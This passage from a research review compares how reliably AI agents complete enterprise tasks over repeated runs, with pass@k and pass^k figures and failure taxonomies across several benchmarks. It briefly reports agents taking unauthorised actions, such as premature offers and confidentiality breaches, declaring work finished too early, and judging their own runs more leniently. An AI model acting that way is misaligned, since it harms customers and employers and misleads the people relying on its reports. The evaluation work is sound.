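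Each subtask should run under three conditions: alone, in the chain with correct records from the earlier stages, and in the chain with whatever the agent itself left behind. The comparisons would separate explanations that a single success rate combines:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Success rates are the same in all three conditions, and whole chains succeed at the rate given by their product | Independent errors multiply |
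| Subtasks are harder in a chain even with correct records | Length itself makes the agent less accurate |
| Subtasks are harder only with the agent's own records | Earlier mistakes cause later ones |
| Whole chains succeed more often than the product predicts | Failures cluster in particular runs |

Published benchmarks already contain most of the necessary parts. APIFlow-Bench has matching single subtasks and chains, and Wan has released 44,362 run transcripts. But regrading the old runs with a check for every subtask would penalise agents for shortcuts that the original instructions allowed, so the chains would need new instructions and new runs. ChainWorld checks every task and mainly lacks separate runs of the 189 tasks in its chains. Those runs would show whether tasks become harder when combined, but only for desktop work and chains of up to four tasks. A test for enterprise agents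 would need longer chains in business software, with company rules that apply throughout.

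## Do agents fail the same tasks every time?

A single failed run can't show whether an agent was unlucky or would fail the task on every attempt. If its failures are random, a company can run the agent again and keep the good result, provided it can tell which result is good and undo the bad ones. If the agent misreads the same rule every time, more attempts only add to the cost. Researchers can tell these cases apart by running each task many times from the same starting records.

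### Two ways to count repeated runs

Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k runs. With a single run, both equal the average success rate, pass@1. Pass@k comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k in 2024 for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed with every customer. Its best agent, which used GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in one run but fewer than 25% in all eight runs.

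Suppose that agent A always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, while agent B has a 50% chance on every task:

| | One run | At least one of four runs | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Retries help agent B a lot but don't help agent A. An employer could still trust agent A with half of the work once it knew which half, but it could not trust agent B with any of it unsupervised.

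To estimate the two measures, researchers run each task n times and count its successes, c. They then average these values over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a. If an agent succeeds at a task in three of four runs, the runs form six possible pairs. Three of these pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

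A simpler estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the power k, but it tends to be too high. In the example, it gives 0.75², or 56%. Li and colleagues use this simpler estimate for ThinkingBox because the other estimate gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. For GPT-5.4 over 20 runs, the simpler estimate is 30.6%, but the model passed only 25.2% of the tasks all 20 times. The figures below for all 20 runs are direct counts.

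### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

ThinkingBox provides the most detailed evidence, because Microsoft's researchers ran every model 20 times on each of its 507 tasks. They published results for 12 models in August 2026 and have since extended the paper to 18.

GPT-5.4 led the original results. Over 20 runs of each of the 507 tasks, it passed 65.36% of runs, solved 91.12% of the tasks at least once and solved 25.25% every time. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its chance of passing a given task all 20 times would have been 0.6536²⁰, or about 0.02%, so it would probably not have done so on any of them. It did so on 128. It also failed 45 tasks all 20 times, which would have been practically impossible if each attempt had a 65% chance of success. The tasks therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for this model.

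Models with similar averages can have very different results on individual tasks. The last column below is calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks always solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks never solved | Share of failed runs on never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
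| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 score within one point of each other on a single run. Astra resembles agent A in the earlier example. On three-quarters of the tasks, it got the same result in all 20 runs, and 70% of its failures were on tasks it never solved. Kimi K3 is closer to agent B. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% every time.

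Microsoft made the same comparison in August with two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, whose averages were then 37.91% and 37.66%. Opus solved 70.02% of the tasks at least once and 13.81% every time, while Kimi solved 84.22% at least once and only 3.16% every time. The revised paper lowers Opus 4.6's average to 32.09%, so the two averages no longer match, but the newer pair shows the same contrast.

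Even 20 runs leave some doubt about individual tasks. An agent with a 14% chance of success would still fail all 20 attempts about 5% of the time. Likewise, an agent that passes all 20 might still have a 14% chance of failing each run. A task that an agent "never" or "always" completes in these runs could therefore turn out differently on the next one.

### Three workdays in CoworkerBench

Barres and colleagues ran each agent three times on every simulated workday in CoworkerBench. The best agent in their November 2026 results, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks where all three of its runs received a grade, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The 50.0% figure has a margin of error of almost ten points either way.

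*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, found a similar gap after running models four times on each of 127 tasks in software such as Notion and GitHub. The best model, GPT-5, passed 52.6% of runs. It solved 68.5% of the tasks at least once and 33.9% in all four runs.

In all three benchmarks, the best model's results were more repeatable than they would have been if all its tasks were equally hard:

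| Benchmark and model | Runs | Solved at least once, predicted | Solved at least once, observed | Solved every time, predicted | Solved every time, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark, GPT-5 | 4 | 95% | 69% | 8% | 34% |
| CoworkerBench, Astra 6.2 | 3 | 97% | 84% | 32% | 50% |
| ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | Almost 100% | 79% | 0.03% | 48% |

The figures for different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the benchmarks use different numbers of runs and passing every run gets harder as that number grows. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass three runs in a row 73% of the time, but 20 in a row only 12%.

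Some agents behave much more randomly than others. Cognition's commercial agent Devin, using Claude Opus 5.5, passed 35.0% of single runs in CoworkerBench. It solved 63.6% of the tasks at least once and 11.1% every time. Those figures are fairly close to the 73% and 4% expected if every task were equally difficult.

GPT-6 Astra, which Barres and colleagues list as Astra 6, was unusually consistent here too. At its highest setting, it solved 40% of the tasks every time, failed 39% every time and had mixed results on the other 21%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar average success rate (47%, compared with Astra's 50%) but had mixed results on 47% of the tasks. The newer Astra 6.2 succeeded more often than Astra 6 but was less consistent, with mixed results on 34% of the tasks.

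Progress during 2026 came mainly from tasks that agents used to fail every time. GPT-5.5, released in April, failed 68% of CoworkerBench tasks on every attempt, compared with 16% for Astra 6.2, released in November. The share solved every time rose from 10% to 50%, and the share solved only sometimes rose from 22% to 34%. Some of the tasks that agents used to fail every time are therefore now solved, but inconsistently.

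More reasoning can have the same effect. When Barres and colleagues raised Claude Fable 5.2 from its low reasoning setting to its highest, the share of tasks it solved at least once rose from 65% to 81%. The share it solved every time rose only from 34% to 36%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scoring only the best of three attempts would show a large gain from the extra reasoning, although the agent had become hardly more dependable.

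Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether memory makes agents more reliable. It has 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping, and the agent attempts each one five times. Without memory, GPT-5.1, an older model, reliably completed fewer than half of the tasks and succeeded in all five runs on only about 30% of the travel tasks. Microsoft expects agents with a record of earlier jobs to make fewer procedural mistakes. These results without memory don't test this, and memory could also make an agent repeat a mistaken procedure more consistently.

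### What changes between one run and the next

The company's records and the request are the same in every run, but results differ partly because the agent's language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Li and colleagues set it to 1.0 for most of the agents, which leaves considerable room for variation. A small difference in an early search can lead the agent to different records and then to a different decision.

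The simulated customer also varies. In τ-bench, the agent's temperature was zero, which removes most of its randomness, while the customer's was 1.0. GPT-4o's results still varied widely between runs, so much of the variation probably began with the customer's wording. Li and colleagues note that their 20 runs test an agent against a range of conversations instead of one fixed dialogue. The customer adds less variation when the builders control it tightly. In STATE-Bench, where the customer follows an exhaustive set of rules for each task, Microsoft attributes only about 1% of the variance to the customer.

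CoworkerBench has more simulated people, and most of what they say is unscripted. Replacing the model that played the coworkers had no significant effect on any agent's overall success rate, but it could change which tasks an agent passed. DeepSeek 4.1's success rates on individual tasks correlated at 0.84 between two sets of runs with the usual coworker model, but at only 0.47 when Kimi K3.1 played the coworkers. The stronger Astra 6.2 was much less sensitive to this change, with a correlation of 0.93.

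Timing adds to these differences in CoworkerBench because the simulated clock advances with each agent turn. An agent that spends a few extra turns reading may receive a colleague's message before it acts rather than after. The same actions at the same simulated times always trigger the same scripted events, so this variation comes from the agent's choices.

Inconsistent grading explains little of the variation. When the judging model graded 1,057 CoworkerBench runs three times each, 98.1% got the same verdict every time. In ThinkingBox, a program compares the records, so identical final states get identical results on nearly all tasks. However, Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, which could make an agent look slightly less consistent than it is.

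Barres and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the differences in success across models and tasks:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Particular models finding particular tasks hard | 36.5% |
| Some tasks being harder for all models | 24.2% |
| Chance differences between runs | 21.0% |
| Some models being stronger on all tasks | 18.3% |

Chance accounts for only about a fifth of failures. The largest share comes from weaknesses specific to one model, so an agent often fails the same task repeatedly while another agent solves it.

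Using a different model for the second attempt instead of the same one made no detectable difference. Two runs of Astra 6.2 solved 79.9% of the tasks at least once, and one run each of the two best models solved 79.5%. The second model's lower overall success rate apparently offset the benefit of its different strengths.

### When a second attempt helps

Retrying a task is usually easier in a benchmark than in an office. Every run starts from fresh records, so a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, and a grader with access to the correct result identifies the successful run. So pass@k reflects a company's success rate with retries only if the company can undo every mistake and recognise every good result.

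The gains from retrying shrink quickly. Astra 6.2's success rate on CoworkerBench rose from 68.2% with one attempt to 79.9% with two and 84.0% with three. If all tasks had been equally hard, the rate would have reached 90% with two attempts and 97% with three. The tasks left after a failure are mostly the harder ones, so each retry is less likely to succeed than the attempt before it.

Pass@3 can count a task as solved even when one of the attempts included a mistake that can't be undone. In the television task, Astra 6.2 sent the advertiser two premature offers. It sent a correction after one of them, but the advertiser had already received the offer. The task still counts as solved because the third workday went perfectly. A real station would have had only one of these days, and trying again would not have withdrawn an offer it had already emailed.

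Other tasks showed the same problem. Astra 6.2 passed some runs and failed others on 32 of the 94 tasks, and on 16 of those 32, at least one failed run included an action the agent was not allowed to take. Some of these actions can be reversed, but completing the task on a retry would not repair a breach of confidentiality or an unauthorised promise.

Changes to records are easier to reverse, but only if someone notices them. Many of the failed ThinkingBox runs left something extra in the records, such as a duplicate, and a second attempt in a live system would start from those records. If the first attempt had issued a refund, for example, the second might issue it again.

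An agent's own judgement is a poor guide to whether it should try again. Of the five models that assessed completed CoworkerBench workdays without seeing the checks, Astra 6.2 was the best at spotting failures and objected to 69% of the failed runs. But it also objected to 30% of the successful ones, and retrying after a successful run risks doing the work twice. Its detection rate was also 33 percentage points lower for its own runs than for other models' runs, after allowing for how often the other judges caught the same failures. The gap was about 25 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.7, while the two Claude models had no clear gap.

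Retries are best suited to work that stays private until someone has checked it, such as drafting a reply or preparing changes in a copy of the records. A program can sometimes do the checking, for example by confirming that a refund matches an order. When an agent must message customers during a job, pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) is a better guide to what an employer can expect than pass@k (the chance that at least one does).

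### Repeated failures and the three explanations

Claude Opus 5 failed 106 ThinkingBox tasks 20 times in a row, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 147. Something specific to those tasks must make the agents fail, because small, independent errors would rarely make an agent fail the same task every time. ThinkingBox tasks require an average of four to nine actions, depending on the domain, and at most 19. Even on a 19-action task, an agent with 95% accuracy per action would succeed about 38% of the time, and its chance of failing 20 times in a row would be less than one in 10,000.

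Random errors remain a plausible explanation for failures on tasks that a model solves in some runs but not others. Only 14% of Kimi K3's failed runs were on tasks it never solved, so random errors could explain up to 86% of its failures. For GPT-6 Astra, the maximum is about 30%. Better accuracy on individual steps would probably help Kimi K3 more than Astra, although the two have almost the same average.

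Missing plans and misunderstood rules fit the repeated failures better than careless slips do. An agent that doesn't know a step is necessary, or is confident in a wrong reading of a policy, will tend to make the same mistake on each attempt. But mixed results don't prove that the failures were slips, because an agent's judgement about a rule can also vary from run to run, as Astra 6.2's did over three days at the television station. Repeated runs can reveal a fixed weakness, but they can't show whether an occasional failure came from careless execution or an uncertain decision.

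Faulty tasks, which no agent can solve, can explain only a minority of the repeated failures in ThinkingBox. Kimi K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have solved at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never solved. Impossible tasks are evidently rare in CoworkerBench too, where all but one of the 100 tasks were solved by at least one agent at some setting.

Ambiguous tasks are harder to rule out. Suppose a policy has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, as may be true of the disputed label in the support case from EnterpriseOps-Gym. An agent that consistently chooses the other reading would fail every time, while an agent that switches between the two would pass about half its runs. The second agent's successes would show that the task can be passed, but not that it is graded fairly. Some tasks that Kimi K3 solves and GPT-6 Astra never does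 could be ambiguous in this way.

Repeated runs could also help explain why the best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym has stayed at 51.1% since July. If the leading models fail mostly the same tasks on every attempt, reviewers should read those tasks first, since they are the most likely to be faulty or to expose a weakness the models share. If each model fails a different set, or the failures change from run to run, faulty tasks are unlikely to be the main reason the score has stalled.

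## What goes wrong in the runs that fail?

The best agent on EmailBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls completed without an observed error. Repeated runs can show that an agent fails a task consistently, but someone has to look at what the agent did to find out why. Researchers on several benchmarks have sorted their failed runs for this purpose, and their results help show whether agents choose the wrong action, carry out the right one badly, or fail to recover after an error.

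### Calls that the software accepts

Singh and colleagues count a call as failed if it returns an error message, if part of a batch fails, or if an attempted change does not go through. A call that moves the wrong email into a folder would still count as successful, so the rate of error-free calls does not measure step accuracy.

Sonnet made an average of 5.7 calls per task. If 99.7% of its steps had been correct and its errors independent, it would have passed about 98% of the tasks. A pass rate of 33.5% would imply a step accuracy of about 82%. This estimate is rough because it counts every failure as an error in the agent's calls, even when the cause was a missing call or a faulty task.

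In one EmailBench task, the agent has to identify which senders have more than half of their emails still unread. Sonnet listed the messages in two calls without an error but, according to the judging model, then got the analysis wrong. The task also has a faulty check. It uses a pattern meant to match any percentage, but the grader searched the answer for the literal characters of the pattern, so it rejected "100.0%" and would have rejected a correct answer too.

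The paper divides failures by whether the agent used any tools:

| Configuration | Calls without an error | Tasks failed | Failed after tool calls | Failed with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 137 | 130 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.1% | 149 | 144 | 5 |
| o3 | 95.8% | 160 | 136 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 159 | 88 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 163 | 92 | 71 |

Only four of Sonnet's calls failed, so in at least 126 of its 137 failed tasks it used tools and met no errors. GPT-5 often failed without trying a tool. Those 71 responses could be refusals, reports that a tool was missing, or invented answers, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which. The configuration labelled o3 used all 15 permitted rounds on 44 tasks and failed at least 38 of them.

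Sonnet also ran out of rounds on a task to create three folders and sort an inbox into them in a fixed order. It moved some messages, listed the inbox again, created the same three folders again, and kept listing messages until it reached the limit. In its final message, Sonnet said it would fetch more mail. It may have lost track of the task, but EmailBench's frozen mailbox could also have misled it, because messages Sonnet had moved still appeared in the inbox.

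Some tasks were unfair to the agents, which had no tools for task boards, the staff directory or contact groups. Every run also used the same employee's mailbox, even if the task named someone else. Singh and colleagues identified 54 tasks with such problems. Sonnet passed 48.1% of them, so leaving them out lowers its pass rate to 28.3%. Lenient grading may explain why Sonnet did so well despite these problems, since 43% of the problem tasks are graded entirely by the judging model, compared with 13% of the rest. Singh and colleagues conclude that they can't estimate how common each cause of failure is from their records.

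### Tool problems in ThinkingBox

Microsoft did estimate such shares for ThinkingBox, by assigning each failed run to one main category. These are the averages for the 12 models in its August 2026 results:

| Category | Share of failed runs | What happened in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 77.5% | A tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup, with no effective recovery |
| Wrong state change | 12.1% | A call changed records successfully but used the wrong record, rule or value, or had a side effect |
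| Response quality | 7.9% | The agent gave an incomplete, contradictory or premature resolution |
| Missing state change | 2.5% | The agent looked things up but never attempted the required change |

The later version of the paper by Li and colleagues, with 18 models, has similar shares: 79.9% for tool usage, 10.3% for wrong changes and 2.9% for runs with no attempted change.

Microsoft concludes that most agents get far enough to attempt the work and then fail while carrying it out, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Each run in the largest category had a tool problem and later failed, but the problem may not have caused the failure. For example, a lookup that finds nothing can be a harmless first attempt, or it can be where the agent starts working on the wrong customer.

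Successful runs contain tool errors too. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compares passed and failed tasks in ServiceNow's software and finds similar error rates in both. Failed tasks were more likely than passed ones to have almost no tool calls, and slightly more likely to have over 30, which suggests that some agents stopped early while others got stuck in loops. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the programs that connect models to tools, 403 of 1,400 runs with full marks contained an error. Microsoft's percentages would be stronger evidence that tool problems cause failures if the same problems were much rarer in ThinkingBox's successful runs.

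Giving each run a single label also hides overlaps. Agents had changed records in 81% of the failed ThinkingBox runs, so more than half of the failures probably involved both a tool problem and a change to the records. Li and colleagues found a wrong value in 78% of the failed runs they examined, so the 12.1% in the table is not an estimate of how often agents leave wrong records behind.

### One missing parameter

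Malay and colleagues read failed runs from EnterpriseOps-Gym by hand and describe four recurring faults:

- The agent skips a lookup and creates a record without finding the records it should link to.
- It uses an identifier that it has not confirmed.
- It makes a change but omits a follow-up action that company policy then requires.
- It declares the job finished too early.

The list of faults does not include estimates of how common each one is. It comes from selected runs in which the agent had made some progress, so it probably under-represents agents that went wrong at the start.

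Their customer-service example shows that an omitted follow-up can be small. The agent had to link a help article to support case CS-0000002, which concerned a NetApp product, and assign the case to Joanne Simpson in a support group called "Case Management". The right article had been retired, so the agent had to republish it before linking it. The group did not exist yet. The policy also required the case to change to "pending" once it had a linked article.

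The agent, a Claude Sonnet model, handled nearly all of this. Its first text search returned articles about the wrong products, so it searched by product number instead and found the right one. It republished the article, created the group, added Simpson and linked the article with the correct label. Then it updated the case:

```
Agent:    update_case(case_id=2, assignment_group_id=81, assigned_to=4)
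Correct:  update_case(case_id=2, assignment_group_id=81, assigned_to=4, state="pending")
```

The software accepted the call, but the case kept its status of "new". The agent passed four of the five checks, which counts as failing the task under strict scoring.

This mistake is hard to classify as either a wrong choice or poor execution. The agent picked the right tool and the right case, so it may have had a sound plan and slipped in carrying it out. It may also have forgotten the rule and left the change of status out of its plan. A tool call consists only of a name and some parameters, so either error can produce the same call. The distinction is clearer for agents that operate a screen. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery in such agents, has separate categories for choosing a button with the wrong function and for choosing the right button but clicking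 in the wrong place.

In the IT task with two incidents numbered INC0000004, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made two mistakes by accepting the first plausible value. It linked a new help article to the wrong incident without confirming the identifier. It also left the article's status at the tool's default, "published", although the user had asked for a draft and the policy prohibited assuming default values.

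In *ClawForge*, Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied early claims of completion more systematically. They gave seven models 362 command-line tasks in which earlier work was incomplete, outdated or contradictory. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 45.3% of the tasks under strict scoring but earned 79% of the available partial credit, which means many of its failed attempts were close to complete.

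The hardest tasks required replacing something that was wrong, and no model passed more than 17.4% of them. In one, the agent had to retire an outdated to-do item for a release in Seattle, then create the correct item and a matching calendar event. A common failure was to do only half of the replacement and stop as if the job were done.

In other tasks, the agent had to resume interrupted work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% of these and Kimi K2.5 only 17%. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to whether the model inspected the existing work before acting. Models that skipped this step tended to duplicate existing tasks or calendar events. This failure to look things up may occur even when every call runs without an error.

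### How the longest APIFlow-Bench runs ended

Wan found that in only seven of the 409 failed runs on APIFlow-Bench's longest chains did the agent report that it was blocked. The other 402 ended with a wrong final answer, though in 169 of them the agent had left the workspace in the right state.

"Wrong final answer" covers several kinds of mistake. In the measuring-station task, it would include leaving out the reference code and reporting a figure from the wrong station. The remaining 233 wrong answers came from runs whose state was also wrong, and the category does not show which step went wrong first.

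Wan describes the pattern as agents losing track of the task at the last subtask, which is plausible for the 169 runs with the right state. But 190 of the 409 failures come from the two chains that no model passed. The condensed instructions for those chains omit steps the grader requires, so these failures may reflect the instructions as well as the agents.

### Why the studies disagree

The four benchmarks seem to point to different culprits: accepted calls that did the wrong thing, tool problems without recovery, overlooked rules, and wrong final answers. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose an agent at the travel company searches for a customer's booking and finds nothing. It then guesses a booking number, adds the quiet-room request to another guest's booking, and tells the customer that the request is in place. The studies would probably describe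 this one run as follows:

| Study | Likely description of the run |
|---|---|
| EmailBench | A failed task with tool calls, possibly with no failed call |
| ThinkingBox | Tool usage: an unsuccessful lookup without effective recovery |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | An unconfirmed identifier, and an early claim of completion |
| APIFlow-Bench | A wrong final answer |

All four descriptions would be accurate. They refer to different points in the same chain of events, so a large share in one study does not contradict a small share in another.

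Even the same term can have different meanings. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a "tool failure" is a missing, incomplete or misdirected change to an application such as a calendar. Such failures appeared in 95.4% of unsuccessful runs. If the agent never attempted the change, Microsoft would put the run in its smallest category, which accounts for 2.5% of failures. *STAGE-Claw* also allows several labels per run. Its seven categories add up to about 445%, an average of between four and five problems per failed run. If most failures involve that many problems, the results of any single-label scheme depend heavily on its rule for choosing the main one.

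Albayaydh and colleagues found more than sixty named error categories in the 27 papers they reviewed and merged these categories into six groups. They acknowledge that another team might have grouped them differently.

Some researchers have a language model assign the causes. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, Claude Sonnet 4 sorted more than 3,600 failed runs. When it repeated the work, the agreement score between its labels was 0.928 out of 1, but a model that misclassifies a type of failure could make the same mistake each time. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in ThinkingBox by basing the labels on fixed evidence in each run's record, though a fixed rule can still pick out a problem that did not matter.

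The mix of failures also changes as models improve. GPT-5 failed 71 EmailBench tasks without making a tool call, while the GPT-5.5 configuration failed only five that way. The EmailBench runs date from May 2026, and most of the models in these studies are older than the leading agents of December, so the failure shares reported here may not describe current agents well.

### Recovery and self-checking

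Based on its failure categories, Microsoft recommends that agents interpret every tool result, change their plan after a failed action, and check the records before reporting success. The advice is sensible, but agents already do some of this, with mixed results.

Agents usually recover from an explicit tool error. *Harness-Bench* reports that recovery followed 89.8% of the tool errors in its general sample. In EmailBench, the GPT-5.5 configuration's next call after an error succeeded only 14% of the time, and 87% of those next calls used the same tool again. These figures look much worse, but they cover only the next call, and a model that issues several calls at once may have chosen that call before it saw the error.

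An agent can recover from a failed tool call and still fail the task. In one *Harness-Bench* task about recovering a certificate, an agent eventually read the necessary file and queried the database, but it never wrote the required plan and failed to create six files. The harness can also interfere with a run. In 38 of 237 runs with one combination of model and harness, a feature that shortens the conversation replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them.

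*When to Intervene?* compares task completion with error recovery in 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every known error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Full recovery therefore still left 40% of tasks failed. Partial recovery was apparently no better than none, which makes sense if a single unresolved error is enough to fail a task. The comparison does not prove that recovery caused the higher success rate, because easier tasks probably have errors that are easier to repair.

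Agents also fail despite checking their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. After producing a complete solution, the agents tried to verify it 99.53% of the time. Many wrong solutions passed the check, and when a check exposed an error, the agents repaired it only 49.36% of the time on average. The repair rate ranged from about 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the strongest.

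Agents with higher repair rates also had higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.98. This is partly expected because each successful repair adds to the final score, and a strong model is likely to do well on both measures. Telling an agent to check its work would probably add little if it already does so almost every time. It needs better ways to detect errors and fix them.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested a remedy of this kind for tool results that look normal but are wrong, such as a negative price. Their program learns simple rules from clean runs, such as that a price is always positive. If a result breaks a rule, the program attaches a note that names the problem and lists tools the agent could use instead, though the agent can ignore it.

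In ToolMaze, a benchmark of faulty tools, the notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Each model attempted the same 80 workflows with and without the notes. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the completion rate rose by 14.0 points for one model and 12.0 for another. The gain there came from notes about order statuses outside the permitted set, while notes about the other fault tested, payments that did not match the order total, had no measurable effect.

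The gain in ToolMaze depended on the list of alternative tools. It disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list and left only the warning, and returned when they restored the list. More detail about the fault made no detectable difference. This suggests that the agents' main difficulty was working out what to do after the warning.

The researchers measured these gains after deliberately corrupting tool results, so the gains do not show how much the notes would help in ordinary office work. In a larger test on AppWorld's simulated apps, the notes had no net effect. When ToolMaze runs had no planted fault, the notes made some succeed and others fail. The program also missed more than half of the faults whose types its rules did not cover.

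Such a monitor would miss the mistake in the NetApp case, because the tool returned a normal result. Catching it would take a check for the policy itself, such as a program that rejects any case with a linked article and a status other than "pending". A company can write checks like this for rules it can state precisely. Self-checking is less promising when the agent has misunderstood who may decide something. In CoworkerBench, models that reviewed the television director's early offer to the advertiser approved of it, so asking them to check again would probably have produced the same answer.
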